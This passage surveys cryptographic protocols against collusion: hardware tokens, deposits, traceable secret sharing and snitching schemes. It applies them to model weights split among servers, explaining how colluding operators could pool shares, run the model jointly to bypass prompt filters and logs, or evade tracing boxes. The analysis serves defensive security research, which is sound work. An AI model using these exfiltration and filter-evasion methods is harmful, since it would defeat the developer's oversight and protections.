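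This result holds under two conditions. First, the equilibria are *computational*, which means that players can only use strategies they can feasibly compute, and that negligible gains don't count. Second, every player must prefer any completed game to an aborted one. Alwen and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, and for many auctions it may be. It looks doubtful for poker, because a player about to lose a large pot would prefer the game cancelled unless quitting cost even more.

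### One adversary for each line

Canetti and Vald independently proposed a finer division the same year in *Universally Composable Security with Local Adversaries* (2012). Alwen and colleagues assign one adversary to each party, while Canetti and Vald assign one to each end of every possible line between two parties, which makes 20 adversaries for five parties. Each adversary sees only its own line. A message from party 1 to party 2 passes through the adversary at party 1's end, then the environment, then the adversary at party 2's end.

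The extra adversaries matter when an honest party is supposed to keep two conversations separate. Suppose A or B sends C a message, and C passes it on to D without revealing who sent it. This protects the source only if C is honest. But an adversary assigned to C sees all of C's lines even when C is honest, so it can match the incoming message with the outgoing one. A definition with one adversary per party therefore can't distinguish a protocol that protects the source when C is honest from one that never does.

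Canetti and Vald found a case that the 2012 definition of Alwen and colleagues gets wrong. The ideal functionality is an anonymous channel with two possible senders, which delivers one message without naming its sender. The real channel delivers messages only from the first sender, so the receiver always knows who wrote. The definition accepts this as a valid implementation, probably because a message from the second sender, though never delivered, can block a later one from the first. A simulator with access to both of the receiver's lines can imitate this blocking, but one with access to a single line cannot. A definition with a separate adversary for each line therefore correctly rejects the channel.

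In this framework, the ideal functionality can also pass messages between chosen simulators, dividing the parties into clusters. For example, it might let parties 1 and 2 talk freely while keeping parties 3, 4 and 5 apart. A secure protocol must give each cluster no more communication than the functionality allows. This would suit a group of share holders in which two belong to the same company, though that application is an inference. The framework of Alwen and colleagues can probably express such clusters too, because its functionalities also have a separate connection to each adversary. The clearer advantage of Canetti and Vald's version is that it can separate the conversations of a single party.

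It also gives a workable definition of *confinement*, which means that even misbehaving parties cannot leak secrets across a fixed boundary. Canetti and Vald test for it by giving a random bit to the environment on the secret side and having the environment on the other side guess it. If the guess is right no more than about half the time, confinement holds. With one central adversary this test is far too strict, because the adversary carries information across the boundary. Only a functionality that hid even the fact that communication had occurred could pass.

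Canetti and Vald proved that two protocols meet their definition. One uses physical boxes that the players handle in a shared room, and it remains secure even if every player is corrupt. The other is a simplified version of the 2009 mediated protocol. Unlike the construction of Alwen and colleagues, it does not need perfectly secure lines between the parties and the mediator, and it tolerates an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt during the run. If the mediator is dishonest, the protocol still gives the ordinary composable guarantee. Canetti and Vald also showed that protocols that meet their definition preserve Nash equilibria.

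Both frameworks still need a physical arrangement or a mediator that keeps the parties apart. Lu wrote in 2022 that researchers conjectured collusion preservation would always require a mediator. Lu also pointed out that if the mediator is dishonest, the parties lose their isolation and may also be unable to identify a cheat or even tell whether the game has ended. By then, Ciampi and colleagues had proposed replacing the mediator with hardware tokens.

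## Replacing the mediator with hardware tokens and deposits

Ciampi and colleagues replaced the mediator with a broadcast channel and a small tamper-resistant device for each party, called a *hardware token*. They posted the design in 2020 and published it in 2022. Lu, one of the three inventors, gives the full protocol and its proofs in a doctoral thesis.

Everyone receives every message on the broadcast channel and knows who sent it. Nobody outside the device can read or change a token's memory, and the token responds only to its owner. An honest manufacturer puts the same secret keys into all the tokens.

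### Two rounds of broadcast

One party acts as leader, and every run has a session number that all the parties know.

1. Each of the other parties gives its token an input, the function to compute and the session number. From the common keys and the session number, the token derives an encryption key, which comes out the same in every token, and a signing key for this party and session. It returns the encrypted input with a signature, and a certificate that proves the signing key is genuine.
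2. The parties broadcast what their tokens returned.
3. The leader puts these messages and its own input into its own token. The token checks the signatures, decrypts the inputs, computes the function and encrypts each party's result.
4. The leader broadcasts the encrypted results. Each party's token decrypts the one meant for its owner.

Only steps 2 and 4 use the channel, so the protocol takes two rounds however complicated the function is. The 2012 mediated protocol needed a two-party computation for every party in every round.

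The drawback is that the leader's token can read everyone's input. If the inputs were weight shares, this token would reassemble the whole model and run it inside one device, which the developer split the weights to avoid. This is an inference, since Lu writes about games. A slower version of the protocol, described below, avoids this problem.

### Why the token picks the random numbers

The token computes a party's random numbers by a fixed rule from the token's secret keys and the session number, so the party cannot redraw them. The token also accepts only one input per session. Once a party has chosen its input, it therefore has only one valid message to send. The 2005 envelope protocol also worked this way, but its players knew their own random numbers.

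The token must accept only one input per session. If it accepted several, a party could try different inputs until the first two bits of the encrypted message matched the first two bits of the input.

Owners must not learn the random numbers either, because they could then use a narrow outside channel to leak far more than it can carry. Suppose Alice knew the key that decrypts her result and could send Bob 128 bits by some other route. Bob already has her encrypted result from the broadcast channel, so the key would let him read all of it, however long it was. The ticket in the 2012 counterexample has the same effect.

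Keeping these numbers inside the token also avoids two of the impossibility theorems from 2005. The proof for broadcast relies on player 2 knowing the key to player 1's cards, but with tokens, neither cheating player ever has that key. Player 2's token could derive it, but will decrypt only player 2's results.

In the proof for private moves, player 1 compares the messages that different guesses would produce. With a token, player 1 sees only one message, and only after committing to a guess, so the token protocol can handle games with private moves. This probably removes one obstacle for a model service, where a user's prompt is a private action. Games of unlimited length may also be less of a problem, because players never learn the keys and so cannot leak them.

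To accept only one input per session, a token must store every session number it has seen, and it must stop working once its memory is full. Lu suggests keeping the list in outside memory, linked by hashes so that tampering is detectable. Another option is a Bloom filter, a compact record that sometimes identifies a new number as one already seen. Such an error wastes a session number but does not affect security.

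### How isolated simulators can invent the same broadcast

As in 2005, all parties hear the same broadcasts, so isolated simulators have to invent identical messages. This time the environment watches the run as it happens, so the simulators cannot reconcile their records after the game and must agree from the start.

Lu solves this with a trapdoor added for the proof. The ideal functionality can get a set of encrypted zeros with valid signatures from the tokens, and it gives the same set to every simulator. The simulators use these in place of the real messages, and corrupt parties cannot distinguish an encrypted zero from an encrypted input. The set contains no information about anyone's input, so giving it to the simulators does not help them communicate.

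The tokens sign with session keys and use their master key only for certificates, so that the signatures in the set are valid for only one session. If the trapdoor revealed the master key, anyone who had it could forge messages in every other session.

The theorem gives a meaningful guarantee only if at least one party is honest. If all the parties are corrupt, Lu's ideal functionality lets them talk to each other. The mediated protocols are stronger in this respect, because an honest mediator keeps the parties apart even when all of them are corrupt.

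### A forbidden message still arrives

A mediator would discard an invalid message. Here, as in the envelope protocol, nobody filters the broadcast channel, so an accomplice receives the message before the honest parties can stop the run.

Ciampi and colleagues' protocol is therefore collusion-preserving only as long as nobody aborts, and sending an invalid message counts as aborting. After an abort, the protocol still guarantees ordinary MPC security, and the parties learn who was responsible, a property called *identifiable abort*. Anyone with the tokens' public master key can check the record and identify the culprit, even if they took no part in the run.

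A player can also signal by quitting. Suppose two cheats agree that one of them will quit after the first hand unless that player's hand contains an ace, and after the second unless it contains a king. About 34% of five-card hands contain an ace, so if the player stays after the first hand, the accomplice learns roughly 1.5 bits of information about it. Lu concludes that definitions that permit aborts cannot rule out such signals, and instead tries to make the signals expensive.

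### Making an abort cost more than it earns

The economic argument uses a framework from *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013), which treats security as a game between a protocol designer and an outside attacker. The designer publishes a protocol, and the attacker then picks the most profitable way to attack it. Lu adapts the framework to split adversaries by letting the attacker choose a separate strategy for each corrupt party.

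The attacker gains an amount *g* by colluding and loses an amount *c* if a corrupt party aborts and the others identify it. The expected payoff is

*g* × Pr[collusion] − *c* × Pr[identified abort].

Lu adds an explicit "collude" command to the ideal functionality to decide whether an attack counts as collusion. The attacker earns *g* only if the simulators cannot imitate the attack without this command. In the token protocol, they need it only when a party sends an invalid message, which always leads to an identified abort. The payoff is therefore at most (*g* − *c*) × Pr[collusion]. If *c* is larger than *g*, every attempt to collude loses money on average. The protocol is then "secure against incentive-driven attackers" in the sense that the attacker does best by following it.

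To make the loss real, the parties put money at stake:

1. Each party pays a deposit *d* into a common fund. This could be a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that pays out money by fixed rules.
2. They run the token protocol over the broadcast channel.
3. Each party that has seen no abort asks for its deposit back. The fund pays only if everyone asks.

If *t* corrupt parties have each deposited *d*, they lose *td* in total when an honest party refuses to ask, so collusion is unprofitable as long as *td* exceeds their joint gain *g*. If two parties would gain $10,000 together, for example, each deposit must be more than $5,000.

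The scheme is flawed because the honest parties lose their deposits too, as Lu acknowledges. After an abort, an honest party would be better off ignoring it and asking for its money back. If all the honest parties do so, the cheats also get their deposits back. There is then an equilibrium in which the cheats collude and nobody punishes them.

Any single party can also destroy everyone else's deposit by refusing to ask, which seems to invite blackmail. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, study this danger for two players who each have some control over the other's deposit. One player can set up a second contract that makes the threat binding. The paper's analysis of the limits of such a threat assumes that the players have fixed identities and can sue each other.

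Lu also describes a fund that takes money only from the culprit. It receives all the protocol messages, checks them and confiscates the deposit of whoever broke the rules. Honest parties then have no reason to overlook cheating. However, a group of cheats can arrange for only one member to break the rules and lose a deposit, so a single deposit has to exceed the group's whole gain, $10,000 in the example. The larger problem is that the messages now pass through the fund. If it runs on a blockchain, the parties communicate through a public notice board, and corrupt parties might talk to each other there. Lu leaves this as an open question.

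Using deposits this way assumes that the gain from collusion is finite and that someone can estimate it before setting the deposit. This is easy in a game with known payoffs. Hubáček and Yeo set each player's deposit at the highest payoff in the game, minus the lowest payoff the player could get by following the recommended moves, plus one. In their version of the game of chicken, the deposit is 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. A stolen language model has no such payoff table, and a government might want the weights badly enough to write off any deposit a share holder could afford.

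### Comparing tokens with a mediator

The table adapts Lu's comparison of the three approaches. Its third column shows whether honest parties can still identify who aborted if the mediator or the tokens are corrupt.

| Approach | Channel and equipment | Identifiable abort | Private actions | Hidden information if someone aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes, 2005 | broadcast, with all parties in one place | yes | no | any feasible amount |
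| Mediator, 2009 and 2012 | star network with an honest mediator | no | yes | at least about log *κ* bits in tasks with several stages |
| Tokens, 2022 | authenticated broadcast and hardware tokens | yes | yes | deterred by deposits |

Here *κ* is the security parameter. The last entry is not really comparable with the two above it, because a party willing to lose its deposit can broadcast as much as it likes before the others stop listening. Against such a party, tokens do no better than envelopes in this column.

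Mediators do not provide identifiable abort, because a corrupt mediator can frame an honest party. It can follow the protocol up to some round and then ignore everything that party sends. The other parties cannot tell this apart from the party quitting, because they have no other connection through which to check.

A corrupt mediator can also let one party learn its result while denying the other its own, and no useful protocol can prevent this. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns dealing with the mediator, and Alice has the last turn. Bob must already know his result by then. If the mediator stops before that turn, fairness requires that Alice can still work out hers, so the turn is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so Alice and Bob could have computed their results without exchanging any messages.

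Lu also proves that tokens with broadcast are a strictly weaker assumption than an honest mediator. One half of the proof shows that an honest mediator can replace the tokens and broadcast. It can run the code of every party's token and imitate broadcast by forwarding each message to everyone with the sender's name attached.

For the other half, Lu gives a task that can be done securely with a mediator but not with tokens. The parties form pairs, and each is supposed to learn only its partner's input. Suppose only one party is honest. Once its partner learns its input, the partner can announce that input on the broadcast channel. All the corrupt parties then know an input that the ideal functionality would have given to only one of them. An honest mediator would have prevented this by ignoring the announcement.

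"Weaker" is meant in the logical sense here, so tokens are not necessarily easier to arrange. The parties need a manufacturer they all trust, and they must still have no way to communicate secretly.

### What survives if the tokens are broken

The security of the two-round protocol depends almost entirely on the tokens' secret keys. If the manufacturer leaks them, anyone who heard the broadcasts can decrypt all the inputs.

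Lu therefore gives a second protocol with *fallback security*. The tokens run an ordinary MPC protocol instead of handing everything to the leader, and each token computes its owner's messages. At the start, the owner gives the token a random string, which the token combines bit by bit with its own random numbers. The owner cannot predict those numbers, so it cannot control the result to hide a message. If the token's keys leak, an honest owner's string still keeps the result unpredictable to everyone else.

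This version would be the relevant one for split weights, because no token would receive all the weight shares. But each token would have to do the work of one server, so it would need to be more like a sealed server than a smart card. Both points are inferences.

How much protection remains depends on what has failed:

| What has failed | Collusion-preserving | Ordinary MPC security | Identifiable abort |
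|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody aborts | yes | yes | yes |
| Keys of all tokens leak, and corrupt parties reprogram their own tokens | no | yes | yes, if the MPC protocol has it |
| Honest parties' tokens are reprogrammed too | no | yes, with a slower protocol | no |
| The broadcast channel is dishonest | no | yes | no |

Lu considers the second row realistic and says it covers most known attacks on hardware tokens. For the third row, Lu only sketches a solution, in which each party computes every message jointly with its own token so that neither sees the other's secrets. The sketched solution cannot provide identifiable abort, because an attacker can program an honest party's token to stop responding.

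The last row is the most relevant to outside channels. A dishonest broadcast channel can let corrupt parties communicate privately, and Lu states that such undetectable communication would make collusion preservation infeasible. Replacing the mediator therefore does not remove the need to isolate the parties.

### Deposits against pooling shares

The deposits in the token scheme penalize only misbehavior on the broadcast channel. If two share holders exchange disks, the record of the run shows no violation and they get their deposits back. No direct successor to the token protocol seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2026, but several groups have designed deposits to address collusion outside the protocol's channel.

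Dziembowski and colleagues want any group that secretly reconstructs a shared secret to produce evidence that one of its members can use against the others. Having the dealer sign every share would not guarantee this. Possession of someone else's signed share would prove a leak, but colluders could strip off the signatures, or run MPC among themselves to learn the secret without seeing each other's shares.

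In the 2024 scheme, reconstruction therefore requires a huge number of hash computations, which are fast on one machine but assumed to be far too slow inside MPC. Colluders cannot hide all of this work in a joint computation, so at least one of them can prove to a judge, such as a smart contract, that the others cheated. The scheme also protects an honest share holder from false accusation, even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire.

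The scheme is meant for secrets that will become public later, such as sealed bids. It looks like a poor fit for a model that runs on shares, because the servers would have to compute jointly on the weight shares continuously, and the scheme is designed to make such joint computation impractical.

Colluders can use deposits too. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) considers conspirators who sign their own contract to fine anyone who reports the others. It proves that no whistleblowing scheme can be unconditionally secure against such contracts, even if the reports are anonymous and expose everyone involved. It also gives a scheme that requires a small deposit and still works when the conspirators deposit roughly *t* times as much, where *t* is the number of dishonest parties needed to break the protocol.

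These results depend on how far the colluders trust each other. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) explains that payments can deter self-interested parties, provided that not too many others are malicious regardless of money. If the members of a coalition would never betray each other, the earlier designs in Gong's comparison can only limit the coalition's size, and only for secrets that lose value as more people learn them. Stolen weights may partly fit that description, since a buyer would presumably pay less for a model that competitors also have.

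Dziembowski and colleagues exclude the case in which one organisation controls enough share holders to reconstruct the secret. Such an organisation can combine its shares without involving anyone who might report it.

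## Why these protocols cannot stop share holders from pooling their shares

Share holders don't need the protocol to steal a model, because each has a weight share on its own disk and can give a copy to another holder. This argument covers every protocol in the preceding sections. Cryptographers defined collusion-freeness and collusion preservation with games and auctions in mind, so applying the definitions to weights is an inference.

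### A proof in three steps

The two servers' inputs are 200 and 133, their shares of the weight 77. The ideal functionality *F* accepts both shares and a prompt and returns the model's answer, and π is any protocol that realises *F* in a collusion-preserving way. Both servers are corrupt, and an outside channel can carry a share from server A to server B.

1. In the real world, the adversary at server A sends 200 over the outside channel. The adversary at server B adds 133, subtracts 256 and gets 77.
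2. In the ideal world, the two simulators have the same inputs and the same outside channel. A's simulator sends 200, and B's simulator gets 77.
3. The environment sees the same result in both worlds, so this attack does not help it to distinguish them.

Alwen and colleagues' 2012 definition requires only that no environment can distinguish the two worlds. The protocol π therefore remains perfectly collusion-preserving even though the developer loses the weights. π doesn't let the share holders communicate any more than the outside channel already allows, but they can already pool their shares over that channel.

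Pooling shares uses no message of π, so no improvement to π can prevent it. The servers could pool their shares on the day they receive them, before anyone has submitted a prompt. They could do the same in the ideal version, where *F* itself, a trusted party, replaces π. A message hidden in a signature, by contrast, is a flaw in the real protocol that the ideal version does not have.

A stricter ideal than *F* would count pooling as a breach, but no protocol could meet it if the corrupt servers together held enough shares to recover the weights. This stricter functionality would store the weights itself and give the servers nothing, so the ideal world would contain no shares to pool. The real servers could pool their shares and produce 77, while simulators that never received anything related to the weight could only guess it. To meet this standard, someone outside the coalition would have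 to keep a share that the coalition needs, so the protocol would still depend on the non-collusion assumption.

The proof also assumes that a server can read its own share. A developer could seal each share in a tamper-resistant device so that the operator could not copy it. The hardware would then prevent the theft, even if the devices ran an ordinary MPC protocol.

### After the run, and when everyone is corrupt

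Share holders can pool their shares after the run even if they were perfectly isolated during it. This does not violate the 2005 definition, because Lepinski and colleagues let players talk freely afterwards. Their reconciliation function is allowed to combine cheating players' records of a card game, so it is also allowed to add two shares, such as 200 and 133.

Lepinski and colleagues do make protocol designers responsible for ensuring that players cannot use their conversation after the game to break the protocol's privacy guarantee. But that guarantee protects the honest players' secrets, and the weights are not a player's secret. They belong to the developer, who need not take part after handing out the shares.

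The 2005 definition also covers only groups of cheating players that leave out at least one player, and the ballot-box and token protocols have a similar limit. In a design with two servers, the servers are the only share holders, so when they collude, no share holder is honest. If the user who submits the prompt counts as a party, one honest party may remain, but the user can object only to messages they see, and they don't see the two operators exchanging disks.

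The mediated protocols of 2009 and 2012 cover the case in which every party is corrupt, provided the mediator is honest. This protection helps against hidden messages but does not stop share holders from pooling their shares, because an outside channel does not run through the mediator.

### Poker hands and model weights

Letting players talk freely after a game of poker seemed reasonable because an opponent's cards are useful only while there are still bets to make. Once the hand is over, they reveal at most something about how that player likes to bet. A protocol that isolates the players during the game therefore protects nearly everything that matters to them.

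Weights keep their value after a run ends. Stopping the protocol does not erase copied shares, and the holders who copied them can wait months before combining them. A model loses value as better ones appear, but probably over months or years. The health fund Maccabi had to keep its bidders in separate rooms for only one auction, whereas a developer would have to keep the share holders apart for as long as the model was worth stealing, even after the service closed, unless it could verify that they had deleted their shares.

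A developer can refresh the shares so that an old copy of one doesn't work with a new copy of the other. If server A adds 50 to its share and server B subtracts 50, they hold 250 and 83, which still add up to 77 modulo 256. An old 200 and a new 83 give 27 instead. Refreshing helps against a thief who breaks into one server in January and the other in June, but two operators who copy their shares on the same day can still combine them.

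### Stealing the weights or just using them

Colluding share holders can misuse the weights with or without rebuilding them. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice for a cryptocurrency wallet whose owner has split the signing key among several servers. The servers can reconstruct the key, or they can use their separate shares to jointly sign payments that the owner never approved.

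By analogy, share holders can run the model together on unauthorised prompts, using the same software as for ordinary runs and without moving any shares.

| | Rebuilding the weights | Unauthorised joint runs |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves a server | a whole weight share, or enough to replace it | ordinary-looking protocol messages |
| What the colluders gain | a file they can copy, alter and sell | answers to their own prompts |
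| Speed of the model afterwards | normal | as slow as MPC |
| If one colluder backs out | the other can keep the weights | the runs stop |

Joint runs should appeal to operators who distrust each other, since neither has to give up its share. They also let the operators bypass any prompt filters or logs the developer uses. The low speed may not matter much to someone who wants only a few answers that the official service would refuse.

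The proof above also applies to joint runs. In the ideal world, the simulators know the corrupt parties' inputs and can run any protocol that the outside channel can carry. An honest mediator could refuse unauthorised runs through the official network, but it could not stop the servers from opening another connection.

A developer who supplies the Beaver triples cannot use them to ration the runs. The servers are supposed to use each triple only once, but reusing one endangers only secrecy, and the result is still correct. In the earlier example, the triple was *a* = 50, *b* = 19 and *c* = 182, and the servers multiplied the weight 77 by the input 3. If they reuse that triple for an input of 10, they open ε = 27 again, and δ = 10 − 19 = −9, or 247 modulo 256. The formula gives 182 + 513 + 12,350 + 6,669 = 19,714, which is 2 modulo 256. The true product, 77 × 10 = 770, is also 2 modulo 256.

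Because of the reuse, servers that know the new input is 10 can also compare the two values of δ and work out that the earlier user's input was 3.

### Tracing a share that somebody sells

Collusion over an outside channel leaves no evidence in the protocol's own record, because nothing unusual happens within the protocol. Such a leak of information is often impossible to detect. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the systems that keep blockchains consistent, where participants can detect and punish active misbehaviour.

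*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) imagines a case in which share holders are tempted to sell. Alice has split a secret among several servers. Trudy advertises that she will pay $100 for each share and promises that no court will be able to convict the sellers. Her advertisement specifies a function that each server should apply to its share before submitting it, for example to encrypt the share or remove identifying marks. It also describes a *reconstruction box*, a program that recovers the secret from enough of these submissions. Bob, who runs one of the servers and is short of money, studies the scheme, concludes that Alice could never prove anything, and is tempted to sell.

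With ordinary secret sharing, Bob is right that Alice could have fabricated any evidence containing his share, because she generated the share herself. In *traceable secret sharing*, Alice and Bob generate his share by a secure two-party computation, and Alice never sees it. If she later obtains the material from Trudy's scheme, a tracing algorithm can identify a seller and produce evidence for a judge. Alice also cannot frame an honest server, even with the help of all the other servers.

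To identify anyone, Alice has to get hold of the functions, the box and the submitted shares. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan suggest that this could happen if Trudy is Alice's agent, resells the material or is caught by the police. They see no hope of identifying anyone if the submitted shares never surface.

*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) removed some of these requirements. Its tracing algorithm only needs to query the box and observe the answers, without knowing how the sellers built it. Its shares are also only twice as long as the secret, whereas the length of the 2021 shares grows with the square of the secret's length. One of its two schemes is based on the polynomial sharing method that many systems already use.

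None of this applies once enough servers get together to recover the secret. They have no need of a collector or a box, and Goyal, Song and Srinivasan call traceable sharing meaningless in that case. The 2024 paper likewise considers boxes built by fewer servers than the threshold. In a design that needs both of two servers, tracing in the 2024 sense might expose one server that offers its share to a buyer, but not two servers that pool. (The 2021 construction does not cover such a design at all, because it requires a threshold of at least four.)

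Later papers have also found weaknesses in tracing itself. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that boxes for which all the earlier guarantees fail are easy to build, and proposed stronger definitions with schemes that meet them. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved an impossibility result for boxes that remember previous queries. Such a box could presumably recognise a series of test queries and stop answering. A thief who offered a stolen model as an online service could easily add such memory.

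The 2021 paper extends tracing to servers that compute on shares, which is closer to running a model. The intermediate values of the computation must then be traceable too, because the servers could otherwise sell those instead of the original shares. The resulting guarantee is much weaker. If all *n* servers are needed and the box always works, the guaranteed probability of identifying a seller is roughly *n* divided by the number of operations in the computation, up to a constant factor.

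Producing one token with a model of 7 billion weights takes about 7 billion multiplications. For five servers, the guaranteed probability is then on the order of one in a billion. This is only a lower bound, and a server that copies its original share may be much easier to trace. Still, the figure suggests that nobody has yet designed traceable computation for anything as large as a language model.

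### Giving colluders evidence against each other

*Secret sharing with snitching*, a scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues, addresses the case that tracing does not cover, in which enough share holders collude to recover the secret. The scheme gives one of the colluders proof it can use against the others.

Colluders can try to avoid creating such proof by rebuilding the secret inside their own MPC protocol, where none of them sees another's share. Holders of weight shares would be well prepared to do this, since their job is to run MPC.

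The 2024 scheme therefore places a puzzle between the shares and the secret. In the version that needs all the share holders, it works roughly like this:

1. Each share holder picks a secret random number, and the dealer picks a short random string *Y*.
2. They run a small MPC protocol that combines the holders' numbers into a single number *X* and computes a hash *Z* of *X* and *Y*. Everyone sends *Z* to a judge, but nobody learns *X*.
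3. The dealer encrypts the secret with a key derived from *Y* and gives the result to the holders.
4. To recover the secret, one holder collects all the numbers, computes *X*, and tries one value of *Y* after another until the hash equals *Z*.

Whoever does this search knows *X*, and can show it to the judge as proof that the others gave up their numbers. An honest holder is safe from false accusation because nobody else can predict *X* without that holder's number. The scheme repeats the puzzle many times because colluders might otherwise solve it inside MPC with a few lucky guesses.

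The length of *Y* depends on how many hashes the colluders could compute inside MPC in the time available. Suppose they could compute about a million, and the scheme uses 128 puzzles. Each *Y* then has 17 bits, and solving all the puzzles takes about 8.4 million hashes on average. An ordinary computer can compute that many in seconds, but that is about eight times as many as the colluders could compute inside MPC.

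Only a colluder who has done some of the search gets the proof. Honest share holders have nothing to report, because they took no part in recovering the secret. Dziembowski and colleagues compare the informer to a criminal who turns crown witness, as opposed to an undercover agent planted by the police. If the colluders leave the search to someone who would never betray them, nobody will use the evidence.

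Colluders might also avoid the problem by giving their shares to a third party they all trust. Bormet and colleagues extended the scheme to cover colluders who have such help, for example from a smart contract. In their version, honest parties also no longer have to compute hashes inside MPC, so designers can choose hash functions that are especially slow to compute that way.

Gong and colleagues argue that even this relies on too many assumptions about how people collude. Share holders might, for instance, collude through a rented cloud server that computes on encrypted data. Their own approach does not depend on the method of collusion. It rewards the first party to prove that it knows something about the secret and fines all the others. A party that expects someone else to be first then does better not to collude.

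The race works only if enough of the colluders care about money. With five share holders, any three of whom can recover the secret, the scheme deters collusion if at most one holder is malicious regardless of cost. If two are, a third could join them, report first and avoid the fine, while the two innocent holders would have to pay. In a two-server design, both operators must care about the money.

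Gong and colleagues can protect innocent servers by restricting which groups can recover the secret. In one example with seven servers, only 7 of the 35 possible trios can do so, and any two servers belong to exactly one of these trios. Two reports are therefore enough to identify the third colluder. No innocent server loses money even if two servers are malicious, but the scheme is guaranteed to deter collusion only if none are. Recovery is also more fragile, because three absent servers can block it, compared with five in an ordinary scheme where any three of the seven suffice.

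A developer could adapt the race to model weights by publishing commitments to blocks of weights, so that an informer could prove a theft by revealing one block. This adaptation is an inference. It would not help against unauthorised joint runs, because nobody learns any weights in such a run. An informer also could not use an answer from the model as proof, because paying users receive answers too.

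### Why the puzzle does not suit a model in use

A scheme that makes joint computation hard is poorly suited to a model that runs on shares, because the share holders must compute jointly to run it. We can again only infer whether a developer could get around this.

If the developer applies the snitching scheme to the weights themselves, the share holders must solve the puzzle before they can run the model, and whoever solves it then has the weights. If the holders instead keep ordinary shares for daily use, colluders can pool those and ignore the puzzle. Adding the slow hashes to the model's own computation would slow down only the honest holders, who would have to compute the hashes in MPC on every run, while colluders would skip them.

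*Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, by Chiang, David and colleagues, comes closer to what a developer would need. It considers a committee whose members hold shares of a decryption key and use them repeatedly without ever rebuilding the key. The members could secretly decrypt any message they liked by running MPC.

To deter this, the sender of each message picks an input to a function that is easy to compute on one machine but infeasible in MPC. The sender hides the message with the function's output and encrypts the input for the committee. At least one member must learn the input to read the message. That member can then prove that the committee decrypted it, without revealing whose key share was involved.

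Solving the puzzle does no harm here because it reveals only one message, not the key. But the method works only because an honest sender builds a puzzle into every message. Share holders who run a model for themselves write their own prompts and would leave the puzzle out. A developer might use the method to detect secret decryption of users' stored prompts, but it would not detect secret runs of the model.

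The developer could also keep a third share of every weight and take part in each authorised run. The other holders could then not rebuild the weights or use the model without the developer. This would prevent both kinds of collusion, but only because the developer would be a share holder who does not collude.

Snitching seems better suited to weights that nobody is using. A developer might encrypt a finished model, split the key, and tell the holders to release it on a set date. Anyone who helped recover the key before then would risk a fine. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for embargoed documents.

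### Where preventing hidden messages still helps

Collusion-free protocols are most useful when the parties have no way to contact each other yet. A developer might choose five share holders from hundreds of data centres and not tell them who the others are. If their servers had private links to each other, one operator could send another a ten-digit phone number, which takes only 34 bits. An honest mediator running a collusion-free protocol would prevent this.

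Anonymous share holders do not have to find each other if a buyer can find each of them, as Trudy's advertisement illustrates. Any operator that knows which model it is serving can answer a public offer. Relatively few organisations could host a large model, so a buyer could also approach them all. Keeping share holders from meeting through the protocol would therefore help most if they did not know what they were holding.

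These protocols may also make collusion easier to investigate. Messages hidden in valid protocol traffic can be provably undetectable, even to someone with a complete record of that traffic, but phone calls, couriers and extra network connections may leave traces. If a protocol forces colluders to use these outside channels, ordinary security measures might detect them, though this is not guaranteed.

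Chiang and colleagues distinguish their work from collusion-free protocols, which rely on corrupt parties being unable or unwilling to communicate. Their own work assumes that the parties do communicate and tries to make them afraid to share their keys. That assumption fits share holders who have ordinary phones and internet connections.

If a developer can isolate the share holders, the protocol may be their only remaining channel, so closing that channel is essential. Otherwise, servers locked in separate buildings could still leak their shares through the random numbers in their messages. Isolation is seldom perfect, so the protocol should also be collusion-preserving. Without this property, it might let the holders turn a short smuggled message into a much longer one, as in the example of the 128-bit ticket.

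## What a limited outside channel would change

A developer who cannot fully isolate the share holders might still slow their outside channel, for example with equipment that restricts what leaves each building. A collusion-preserving protocol won't enlarge that channel. Whether the weights are then safe depends on how many bits the colluders need to exchange, which can be far fewer than a share contains. Most published work concerns secrets in general, so the figures below for weight shares are inferences.

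### Sending a whole share

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each, or one terabyte in total, and two servers hold additive shares of them. Each share is as large as the full set of weights. To collude, one server only has to send its share to the other, a transfer of 8 trillion bits.

| Speed of the outside channel | 7 billion weights (7 GB) | 1 trillion weights (1 TB) |
|---|---|---|
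| 10 Gbit/s | 6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 16 hours | 93 days |
| 1 kbit/s | 1.8 years | 250 years |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) groups leaks by how much time they leave for a response. Some finish before anyone can intervene, some take days or weeks, and some are so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. For the large model, a limit of 1 Mbit/s would give security staff three months to notice, and a limit of 1 kbit/s would make the theft pointless. But MPC can currently run only small models, which a bandwidth limit protects least because they take less time to send.

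Colluders can also settle for a less precise copy of the weights. If server A sends only the upper four bits of its share, 200, server B receives 192. B adds its own share, 133, and subtracts 256 to get 69, so it knows that the weight, which is actually 77, is between 69 and 84. This halves the traffic, and many models still work well with weights rounded to four bits.

### Why the size of the share file is misleading

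MPC systems often store each number in 64 bits to leave room for large intermediate results. The share file for the trillion-weight model is then eight terabytes instead of one, but stealing the model takes no longer.

The reason is easier to see with 16-bit shares. Suppose server A holds 51,400 and server B holds 14,213. The shares add up to 65,613, which is 77 modulo 65,536, so the weight is 77. Server A sends only the lowest eight bits of its share, which are 51,400 modulo 256, or 200. The lowest eight bits of B's share are 133, and 200 + 133 is again 77 modulo 256. This also works with 64-bit shares because, however long the shares are, B's share leaves only 256 possibilities for A's, one for each possible weight, and eight bits are enough to pick the right one.

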